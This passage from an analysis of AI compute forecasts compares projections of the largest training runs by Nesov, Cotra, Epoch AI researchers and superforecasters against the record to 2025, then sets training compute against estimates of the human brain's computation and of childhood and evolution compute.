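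A sixfold larger budget corresponds to about five years of hardware progress, so the second 2,000-fold increase arrives around 2045 instead of 2050. Spread over 22 years, it is growth of 1.1-fold a year. Multiplied by 1.4 for cheaper hardware, this gives about 1.55, almost the same as the commenter's estimate:

1.3 (production) × 1.2 (speed per area) ≈ 1.1 (spending) × 1.4 (price-performance) ≈ 1.55

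The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The dot-com comparison supports a threefold increase, and the rest of the increase comes from assuming that the 2050 system uses two years of investment. Without that assumption, the date is about 2047. The commenter's long-run production figure is also a guess about how fast an industry builds factories after its largest customers stop increasing their orders.

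One company's share of the world's chips may matter more than either of them allowed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, including research, training and serving customers, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. A company whose share rose from 15% to 50% would have 3.3 times as much compute, a gain equal to three and a half years of hardware progress, without any increase in chip production. A crash could cause this if failed companies sold their data centres cheaply to a survivor.

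Nesov expects a crash. He foresaw "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base. For example, suppose that spending on the largest system halves to $70 billion, doesn't start to recover until 2035, and then grows 1.18-fold a year to reach $840 billion in 2050. Spending in 2040 would be about $160 billion, compared with $370 billion if it had risen smoothly. The crash would cut compute in 2040 by more than half without changing compute in 2050. A crash with a weaker recovery would lower both.

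### A ceiling at 1% of GDP

Ajeya Cotra made her projection for a 2020 report on AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. She wanted to know when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated the compute needed from biological quantities, and separately projected the compute available by multiplying spending on the largest run by FLOP per dollar.

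Cotra's model has spending on the largest training run reach $1 billion in 2025, which implies doubling about every six months from 2020. After 2025, spending doubles every two years. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives Cotra's reasons, starting with how much money companies could raise. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and had market values about ten times as large. Cotra thought that such a company could borrow another 10% to 50% of its market value for a sufficiently promising project, so by 2040 it could spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost two to ten times as much as the compute for the final run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

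Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years means doubling every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two. Hadshar lists an average doubling time of 2.5 years for the period after 2025, when spending growth gradually slows.

Cotra assumed that spending on a single training run could reach 1% of the largest economy's GDP and would then grow with that economy at 3% a year. She based this ceiling on large government projects. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost 3.6%, spread over its four peak years.

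Her model assumes that a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this amount doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 10²⁴. She considered this her least reliable forecast, especially after about 2040. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the improvements she had in mind for the first twenty years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of three, chips designed for deep learning a factor of six, and three kinds of economic savings a factor of two each. The savings would come from spreading research costs over more years, from lower sale prices as progress slows, and from mass production. Together these improvements multiply to 144, but doubling every 2.5 years gives a factor of 256 over the same period, so her rate assumes some gains that she could not identify.

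These inputs are enough to calculate when spending reaches the ceiling. Carey's figure of $200 billion for 1% of US GDP in 2018 grows to about $245 billion by 2025, or 245 times the cost of the largest run in Cotra's model. Spending grows by a factor of 1.41 a year and the ceiling by 1.03, so the gap closes after

ln 245 / (ln 1.41 − ln 1.03) ≈ 17 years,

in about 2042. The projection then looks like this:

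| Year | Cost of largest run | FLOP per dollar | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1bn | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | $5.7bn | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2040 | $180bn | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 2042 (ceiling) | $410bn | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 2050 | $515bn | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10³² |

Training compute grows 1.41 × 1.32 ≈ 1.87-fold a year until spending reaches its ceiling. Afterwards it grows 1.03 × 1.32 ≈ 1.36-fold a year, slightly slower than in Nesov's projection. FLOP per dollar reaches its own ceiling around 2078, after which compute grows only as fast as the economy and a tenfold increase takes 78 years. The ceiling on FLOP per dollar is probably much too high for ordinary chips, because the energy limit that Ho and colleagues estimated corresponds to roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per dollar, which Cotra's price trend passes in the late 2050s.

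The change is less abrupt in the actual model. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that Cotra used logistic curves, which start out exponential and flatten as they approach a limit. Such a curve reaches only half the ceiling in 2042. It gives about $120 billion for 2040, close to the $100 billion she had reasoned her way to. For 2050, it gives about 8% less than the calculation above. A doubling time of 2.5 years would delay reaching the ceiling until 2047 but would hardly change the figure for 2050, because spending would have reached the limit by then either way.

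The ceiling applies to the cost of the run, and the system used for it would cost far more. A hundred-day run uses about 7% of a system's four-year life, so a $410 billion run implies a system worth about $6 trillion, or a seventh of US GDP in 2042. A nine-month run would need a system worth a little over $2 trillion. Nobody would build such a system for one model, so Cotra's path requires an AI industry large enough to use it the rest of the time. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are poor guides to whether that will happen, since neither left behind equipment that its owner could rent out.

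### Cotra's inputs against the record

Cotra's inputs, chosen five years earlier, give 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025, close to Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶. The match is partly luck, because her two errors offset each other. The run cost about $490 million, half of what she expected, but each dollar bought 10¹⁸ FLOP, two and a half times her estimate.

She had revised both inputs in 2022. After technology shares fell, she correctly judged a billion-dollar run by 2025 to be less likely. She also raised FLOP per dollar almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, because Nvidia's A100 had turned out to be two to three times better value than the V100, her earlier reference, large companies paid two to three times less than advertised rental prices, and utilisation had risen from a third to a half. Hadshar found the new figure closer than the old one to an Epoch AI estimate for the best GPUs. The new figure was still nearly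 four times too high compared with the actual cost of training Grok 4.

The growth rate after 2025 is harder to judge. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay that uses Epoch AI's data, finds that Cotra's projections of spending and the price of computation were close. But it estimates that compute actually grew 3.6-fold a year, faster than she projected, partly because developers also trained for longer, which she had left out. If that pace lasted until 2030, the largest run would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than thirty times her figure. From Grok 4 to Astra, compute grew about 1.8-fold a year, which is much closer to her rate. However, that rate comes from only two estimates, and the fast growth of developers' budgets suggests that larger increases will follow.

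Other forecasters did far worse. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts discussed and predicted risks to humanity. Two of the questions, on the cost of the largest AI experiment and the price of computation, roughly match Cotra's inputs. They asked for forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050, and Hadshar calculated growth rates from the answers. About thirty superforecasters answered each question.

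| | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, median (90% range) | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of largest run | $1bn in 2025 | $35m in 2024 ($10m–$70m) | $490m in 2025 |
| Spending doubles every | 2 years | 8.4 years (6.7–11.2) | 7–10 months |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 (3.6 × 10¹⁷–1.5 × 10¹⁸) | 10¹⁸ in 2025 |
| FLOP per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years (2.6–7.5) | about 2 years |

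The median superforecaster's numbers imply that the largest run in 2050 would cost about $300 million, which Grok 4 exceeded in 2025. Multiplying cost by FLOP per dollar gives a largest run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, with compute growing 1.29-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would match Grok 4's compute in 2036 and Astra's in about 2039.

The teams' written arguments explain much of this. One team observed that the cost of the largest runs had stayed around $10 million for several years. Another pointed out that on OpenAI's old trend a run in 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. Several teams, one of them citing AI Impacts, argued that rapid growth couldn't last much longer because it would soon exceed the budgets of even the largest companies. The teams were right that the old trend had broken, but they mistook a slowdown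 from elevenfold growth a year to roughly fourfold for a plateau. Concluding that spending has peaked because the step from Grok 4 to Astra was modest could repeat that mistake.

Many of the superforecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor, while those who gave higher figures started, like Cotra, from what companies or governments could afford. Some used outdated hardware prices. On one team, five of the eight members relied on faulty data and predicted prices worse than buyers could already get. The experts' answers were generally closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, by about a factor of ten.

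### A gradual fade

In their 2022 projection for Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla extrapolated from historical growth in training compute and did not forecast spending or the price of computation. Training compute had doubled every twenty months before 2010 and every six months since. They assumed that growth would eventually return to the slower rate, and the year in which this happens is the reversion date.

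To estimate the size of the largest training run after spending levels off, researchers repeated Carey's calculation with their own data on compute growth. The result depends on how fast computation gets cheaper and on how much specialised hardware helps.

| Scenario | Price of computation falls tenfold in | Extra time from specialised hardware | Fast growth lasts until | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
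| Bearish | 12 years | very little | 2030 | 75% |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 3 years | 2034 | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 years | 2040 | 5% |

The weights are the researchers' best guesses. Each scenario covers a range of dates around the one shown, and the weighted average is about 2031.

They then simulated 10,000 paths. For each path they drew a reversion date R at random and re-estimated both growth rates from a random sample of the historical data. The growth rate in year t is a weighted geometric mean of the fast rate and the slow one:

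growth rate = (fast rate)^w × (slow rate)^(1 − w)

w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2 × (R − 2022)²))

The weight w is 1 in 2022, when growth is entirely at the fast rate, and approaches zero long after the reversion date. With doubling times of exactly six and twenty months, compute grows by the following factors:

| Growth of compute in | Reversion in 2030 | Reversion in 2034 | Reversion in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
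| 2030 | 2.4× | 3.0× | 3.4× |
| 2040 | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.4× |
| 2050 | 1.5× | 1.6× | 1.8× |

The simulations gave these results for the largest training run, with a range of two standard deviations around the median:

| Year | Median (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) | Median growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10²⁵·⁹⁰ | 10²⁵·³³–10²⁶·¹⁴ | |
| 2030 | 10²⁸·⁶⁷ | 10²⁶·⁷¹–10²⁹·⁴⁷ | 3.6× |
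| 2040 | 10³²·⁴² | 10²⁹·²⁷–10³⁴·⁷¹ | 2.4× |
| 2050 | 10³⁵·²⁶ | 10³¹·⁷⁸–10³⁸·⁸⁶ | 1.9× |
| 2060 | 10³⁸·¹⁰ | 10³⁴·³⁵–10⁴²·⁴⁹ | 1.9× |
| 2070 | 10⁴⁰·⁷⁹ | 10³⁶·⁸³–10⁴⁵·⁴⁹ | 1.9× |
| 2080 | 10⁴³·³² | 10³⁹·⁰⁴–10⁴⁸·¹⁸ | 1.8× |

The 2025 projection in the first row was too low. Grok 4 took about 10²⁶·⁷ FLOP, more than three times the top of the range and six times the median. GPT-4 had reached the bottom of the range by March 2023. One likely reason is that the researchers fitted their trend to notable models in general, which puts the line below the largest models of its time. This kind of error shifts the whole projection by a constant factor, so it matters much less for 2050 than the growth rates do.

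Growth also slows somewhat later in these scenarios than the researchers intended, because the fade doesn't match their description. They describe w as one half at the reversion date, but their formula gives exp(−½), or 0.61. It falls to one half only when 18% more time has passed since 2022, which means 2031 for a reversion date of 2030, and 2043 for a reversion date of 2040.

That delay is too small to account for the later rows. A doubling every twenty months is growth of 1.52-fold a year, yet the median path grows 1.9-fold a year in the 2040s. Under the published formula, growth in that decade would average about 1.5-fold a year if the reversion came in 2030, 1.7-fold if it came in 2034 and 2.0-fold if it came in 2040. The median therefore grows almost as fast as the bullish scenario, which has a weight of only 5%. By the 2070s every scenario should be growing about 1.5-fold a year, but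 the median path is still growing 1.8-fold. The published description of the method doesn't explain the difference. If growth had slowed to a doubling every twenty months in 2040, the median for 2050 would be about 10³⁴·², a tenth of the published figure.

Even a doubling time of twenty months is too short if spending stays flat. In the bearish scenario, the price of computation falls tenfold in twelve years, so hardware improves only 1.21-fold a year. For training compute to keep doubling every twenty months, spending would have to grow by 25% a year indefinitely. The simulation uses this slow hardware progress to calculate when fast growth ends, but the growth rate it uses afterward would require much faster progress if spending stayed flat.

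Epoch AI called the results projections, not predictions. It expected that once budgets grow only as fast as the economy, compute might take substantially longer than twenty months to double. The six-month doubling trend also depended partly on training runs getting longer, which can't continue indefinitely.

### Three orders of magnitude by 2050

The comparison below also includes Nesov's plateau with hardware improving only 1.25-fold a year, which is the central estimate if chip research stops growing when AI spending does.

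| Projection | 2030 (FLOP) | 2040 (FLOP) | 2050 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, 1.4× a year after 2028 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 8 × 10³¹ |
| Nesov's 2028 run, then 1.55× a year (chip supply) | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10³² |
| Nesov's 2028 run, then 1.25× a year | 8 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10³⁰ |
| Cotra, ceiling at 1% of GDP | 9 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³² |
| Superforecasters' median inputs | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
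| Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla, median | 5 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10³² | 2 × 10³⁵ |

The median projection of Besiroglu and colleagues is half of Nesov's figure in 2030 but more than 2,000 times as high by 2050. Most of this change happens in the 2030s, when their median rises about 5,600-fold because fast growth has not yet fully faded, while Nesov's figure rises 29-fold. In the 2040s, their median rises another 690-fold and Nesov's figure another 29-fold.

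If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025 and 1.4 times as much each year after that, the median training run projected by Besiroglu and colleagues would cost about $9 billion in 2030, $1.7 trillion in 2040 and $40 trillion in 2050. The last figure is roughly three quarters of 2050 US GDP, assuming 3% annual growth. Even if hardware improved 1.5-fold a year, the 2050 run would cost about $7 trillion. A forecaster who believes in a ceiling on spending cannot also accept this median. The bottom of Besiroglu and colleagues' range for 2050, 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, is close to what Nesov and Cotra project.

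The agreement between those two is something of a coincidence. Nesov's $140 billion is the price of a system, so a run of three and a half months accounts for about $10 billion of it. Cotra projects a $515 billion run in 2050, about fifty times as much. But Nesov assumes about five times as much computation per dollar as Cotra in 2028, and his price falls faster, so the ratio reaches about twenty by 2050. This offsets most of the difference in spending and leaves the two projections within a factor of three of each other. With Cotra's spending and Nesov's prices, the largest run of 2050 would use about 4 × 10³³ FLOP.

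Such a combination would require the industry to keep outgrowing the economy into the 2040s, so spending would not really plateau until then. If spending does level off around 2028, the main uncertainties are how much of its largest system a developer uses for one run, how fast hardware improves, and whether spending rises slowly afterwards. If a run uses a quarter of the system and hardware improves 1.25-fold a year, the largest run of 2050 would take about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If it uses the whole system and growth is 1.55-fold a year, it would take 8 × 10³² FLOP.

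## Amounts of computation compared with the human brain

Many forecasters try to make sense of amounts like 10³⁰ FLOP by comparing them with the human brain. "Brain-level compute" can mean the FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a working brain does, the total FLOP at that rate over eighteen years (childhood compute), or the FLOP needed to simulate all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to the human brain (evolution compute). The lowest estimate of childhood compute and the highest estimate of evolution compute are almost thirty orders of magnitude apart.

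Training compute is a total, so it can be compared only with estimates of the brain's total computation, while estimates of the brain's computation per second can be compared with the speed of a chip. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the maximum speed of one H100, is more likely than not enough. This assumes that the right software already exists, and in machine learning, producing the software takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that needs 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

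Estimates also differ because some authors estimate the computation needed to match the brain's results, and others the computation needed to copy its biology. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. A faithful copy of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The report calls the imitation a simulation and the copy an emulation, though most other authors use "simulate" for both.

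Carlsmith is interested only in matching the brain's results. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge with one old bridge as a guide. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Studying the brain can likewise show that some amount of computation is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

### Scaling up from the retina

One way to estimate the brain's rate of computation is to find a part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do, and scale up. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs about 10⁹ calculations per second to do the work of the retina, which processes images before they reach the brain. He multiplied this by about 100,000 to allow for the brain's larger size, which gave 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Carey uses a somewhat lower version of Moravec's estimate, 3 × 10¹³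 FLOP/s.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the same with other parts of the brain. Researchers at the University of Texas had modelled 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, using about 10⁸ calculations per second. That is 10,000 per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons. He got 10¹⁴ from a model of how people locate sounds. Eric Drexler later compared the brain with deep-learning systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text, and also concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was enough.

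All of these estimates assume that the rest of the brain needs about as much computation for its size as the part that was studied. Carlsmith doubts this for the retina, which is very different from the rest of the brain. The software may also do less than the tissue it is compared with. Some recent neural networks that predict the activity of retinal cells need much more computation than Moravec estimated.

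### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives more weight to an estimate based on the brain's own signals. Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which pass to other neurons at junctions called synapses. A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each receives a spike 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, and that a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of a spike:

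10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1–1 spikes per second × 1–100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Many older estimates assume a much higher spike rate. Nick Bostrom's 1998 calculation, for example, used 100 spikes a second and arrived at 10¹⁷ operations per second. But spikes use energy, and a 2003 study calculated that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, have enough for an average of only about 0.16 spikes a second. An average of 1.8 a second, it calculated, would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

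Counting 1 FLOP per spike means modelling each spike as a single addition that raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount. In reality, the effect builds up and fades over time. One published model uses 40 FLOP for this, and Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 allows for other complications.

Determining when neurons fire also takes computation. Depending on the model, this takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, so 10¹¹ neurons again need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Learning is the most uncertain part. Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOP per spike, partly because adjusting an artificial network by the usual method takes only about as much additional computation as running it. Adding the three parts roughly triples the result, which is a small change compared with a range of four orders of magnitude.

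The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. If a computer had to update every synapse a thousand times a second, it would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Single neurons may also do more than standard models assume. A 2020 study imitated a neuron in detail with an artificial network that used about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, the whole brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than that.

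He consulted more than thirty experts, but warns that those who agreed to talk may have been more sympathetic to low estimates. Neuroscience also has a poor record with much simpler systems. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but in 2020 nobody could simulate a worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models could reproduce some specific behaviours. Researchers have also applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor that they could observe and manipulate completely. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not explain how the chip processed information.

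### Simulating the biology

Copying the brain's biology takes more computation than matching its results, and the amount depends on the level of detail. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) summarises estimates of both from Kurzweil's 2005 book. He estimated that an emulation needs 10¹⁹ calculations per second, because the brain performs about 10¹⁶ synaptic transactions a second and modelling each one in detail takes about a thousand calculations. He thought 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what each region does.

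A common choice for detailed simulation is the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates how charged atoms flow through a neuron's membrane to produce a spike. Simulating one neuron this way takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s, so a whole brain needs

10¹¹ neurons × 1.2 × 10⁶ FLOP/s = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carey gives the product as 10¹⁸, almost ten times too high. His other reason for using 10¹⁸ was that it was the median of the estimates AI Impacts had collected. A 2008 roadmap for brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also gives 10¹⁸ as the requirement for a network of spiking neurons. Carlsmith points out that this figure doesn't fit the roadmap's usual method, and the inputs he lists multiply to 10¹⁹.

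The same roadmap estimates 10²⁵ FLOP/s for simulating the metabolome (the small molecules involved in the cells' chemistry), 10²⁷ for the states of protein complexes and 10⁴³ for the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought the necessary level of detail lay between spiking neurons and the metabolome. That range spans seven orders of magnitude, even though the participants probably took emulation more seriously than most neuroscientists do.

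Newer work has not narrowed the range much. Zanichelli and colleagues consider hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows which biological details matter. They estimated the requirements for two relatively simple models. In one, each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. The other divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and lets synapses become temporarily stronger or weaker with use. They concluded that simulating a human brain with either model would require a large cluster, but no more than xAI's first Colossus data centre, whose 100,000 H100s could in theory perform 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Another team has used 14,000 GPUs for a simplified model at human scale.

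These simulations typically update every synapse 10,000 times a second, or 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ updates a second for a human brain. Updating synapses only when a spike arrives would reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude, though the reduction is smaller in large networks where many neurons fire at once. Both models leave out long-term changes in the synapses, so a simulated brain could not form new memories or learn anything from 18 years of simulated experience.

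### Energy, memory and communication

The brain's energy use gives a rough upper limit on the computation needed to match it. Under Landauer's principle, a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Sandberg's published limit is more than twice as high because he assumed less than half as much energy per bit. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than such limits suggest, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

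Memory may be a greater obstacle than speed. The 2008 roadmap's storage estimates range from 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10²⁸ bits. Even if each of 10¹⁴ synapses needs only five bits, the total is about 60 terabytes, which would fill the memory of almost 800 H100s. So one H100 might be fast enough to match a brain but have less than 1% of the memory it would need. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he could not store its 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths and had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step.

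AI Impacts estimated how many signals pass between the brain's neurons each second, and from this estimated that computers handling the same traffic would usually have 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is a useful check on the other estimates because moving data often limits computers. Memory has improved more slowly than processing speed, and the links between chips more slowly still, only 1.4-fold every two years according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A projection that counts only FLOP therefore underestimates how hard large brain simulations will be.

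| Estimate | Method | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as used by Carey | Scaling up the retina | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith | Counting spikes at synapses | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, matching function | Synaptic transactions | 10¹⁶ |
| AI Impacts | Communication | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | Simulation | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | Simulation | 10¹⁸ |
| Kurzweil, emulation | Simulation | 10¹⁹ |
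| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | Simulation | 10²⁵ |

### Childhood compute

Childhood compute is any of these rates multiplied by 5.7 × 10⁸, the number of seconds in eighteen years. Carey proposed this amount as a milestone for AI training. He reasoned that a program trained with this much compute should learn to solve about as wide a range of problems as an eighteen-year-old can, if it learns as efficiently as a person, has similar built-in knowledge and receives similar data.

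AI systems usually need many more examples than people do, so Carey added a second milestone for slower learners. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games against itself before it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. At an hour per game, a person would need 285 years to play that many. Running a brain simulation for 285 years instead of eighteen takes sixteen times as much compute.

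| Rate (FLOP/s) | 18 years (FLOP) | 285 years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10²³ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 10¹⁸ | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 9.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 10²⁵ | 5.7 × 10³³ | 9.0 × 10³⁴ |

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a childhood takes about twice the compute used to train GPT-3 and a thirty-fifth of that used to train GPT-4. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, it takes about as much as Grok 4. Developers have already passed several of these totals, so Carey's reasoning can be checked against real systems. GPT-4 could not learn an unfamiliar job from experience the way an eighteen-year-old can. Either 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too low an estimate for the brain or, more likely, GPT-4 did not meet Carey's other conditions, since it learned far less efficiently than a child and from very different data.

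The allowance for slow learning is only a guess. General intelligence probably takes more examples than Go does, which would raise the total. But future systems can start with human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero didn't have, and that might lower it. The original AlphaGo did start by studying human games, but it used far more games in total than AlphaGo Zero needed. Carey's estimate of about a tenth as many leaves out about 30 million games that DeepMind had AlphaGo play against itself to train the network that judged positions.

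### Evolution compute

An eighteen-year-old's brain is not the product of eighteen years of learning alone. Evolution had already shaped its structure and its way of learning. A developer who knew nothing about how to build such a brain might have to repeat that search, and Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost in a 2012 paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*

They began with the number of neurons alive at any one time. If each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals. Carey uses their figures to calculate the cost of simulating these neurons for a billion years, or 3.2 × 10¹⁶ seconds:

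10²⁵ neurons × 3.2 × 10¹⁶ seconds × 1–10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron ≈ 3 × 10⁴¹–3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP

The range is wide because neuron models differ in how much computation they need. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives a total of 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons raise the total to 4 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, and neurons with many compartments raise it to about 10⁵¹ FLOP. The lowest figure in the range requires models that represent whole groups of neurons at once. Even that figure is about 400 million times the highest projection for 2050 if spending levels off in 2028.

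The total covers only nervous systems. Simulating the animals' bodies and environment could take a great deal more computation. But evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and a search that was could skip most of the computation. Shulman and Bostrom thought such shortcuts might need to save as many as thirty orders of magnitude to make repeating evolution on a computer feasible. Carey expects people to design most of the learning algorithm, which would take almost no computation compared with simulating evolution, so he thinks AI will need far less than this total.

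### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra wanted to estimate the training compute for transformative AI without having to choose between a childhood and evolution. For her 2020 report, she used six biological anchors, each of which gives a probability distribution for the FLOP needed with the algorithms of 2020. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* describes how they work:

| Anchor | Biological quantity | How it becomes training compute |
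|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation during a childhood | Taken as the training total |
| Evolution | Computation since the first animals with neurons | Taken as the training total |
| Short-horizon neural network | Rate of the human brain | Sets the size of a model that gets feedback almost at once |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Rate of the human brain | Same, but feedback takes longer |
| Long-horizon neural network | Rate of the human brain | Same, but feedback takes much longer |
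| Genome | Information in human DNA | Sets the number of parameters of a model with a long horizon |

The neural-network anchors start from the brain's rate of computation and allow for software that is less efficient than the brain. This gives the computation needed to run the finished model, which is then used to estimate its number of parameters. Results from machine learning indicate how many data points a model of that size needs. The effective horizon is how long the model has to run before it gets one useful piece of feedback, which comes with every word in predicting text but might take months for a task like running a company.

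The horizon can matter more than the size of the brain. For example, suppose a model runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, has 10¹⁴ parameters and needs one data point per parameter. With a horizon of one second per data point, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP. With a horizon of an hour it takes 3.6 × 10³² FLOP, and with a horizon of a year, 3 × 10³⁶. The genome anchor needs far fewer parameters, because human DNA holds only about 750 megabytes of information, but its long horizon offsets much of that reduction.

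Cotra weighted and combined the six distributions. She made a small correction because the lifetime anchor gave considerable probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing transformative AI. The combined distribution gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

A shorter calculation, *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), shows that much of this spread remains even without the evolution anchor. It converts Carlsmith's range into models with 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters, which would need 10¹² to 10²⁶ data points, depending on the task. Multiplying parameters by data points gives roughly 10²⁴ to 10⁴² FLOP. These figures are upper bounds because they assume that each task uses the brain's full capacity, while recognising a handwritten digit or choosing a good Go move takes a much smaller network.

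### Whether the comparisons are informative

The best-known critic of such estimates is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI. In a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Counting operations instead of watts doesn't solve this problem, because the number of operations depends on the algorithm, and nobody knows which algorithm the first human-level AI will use.

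Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors are more useful for setting bounds than for picking a date. He thought their most reliable lesson was that even very high requirements, such as those of the long-horizon and evolution anchors, would probably become affordable this century. If so, human-level AI would not require a brilliant new algorithm. The comment on Cotra's report argues that this depends on her overly optimistic assumption that the price of computation will halve every two and a half years for fifty years. Under the more conservative assumptions that Cotra also tested, the computation required by the evolution anchor would still be far from affordable in 2100.

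Treating the totals as upper bounds only partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. Childhood compute is enough only for someone who already has a learning algorithm as good as the one evolution produced. Evolution compute doesn't assume such an algorithm, so it is a truer upper bound, but it is too high to be much use for forecasting the next few decades. The neural-network anchors are easier to defend because they also use measurements of how real models learn, but those measurements change. In 2022 DeepMind showed with Chinchilla that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data, so the 2021 Fermi estimate was partly out of date within a year.

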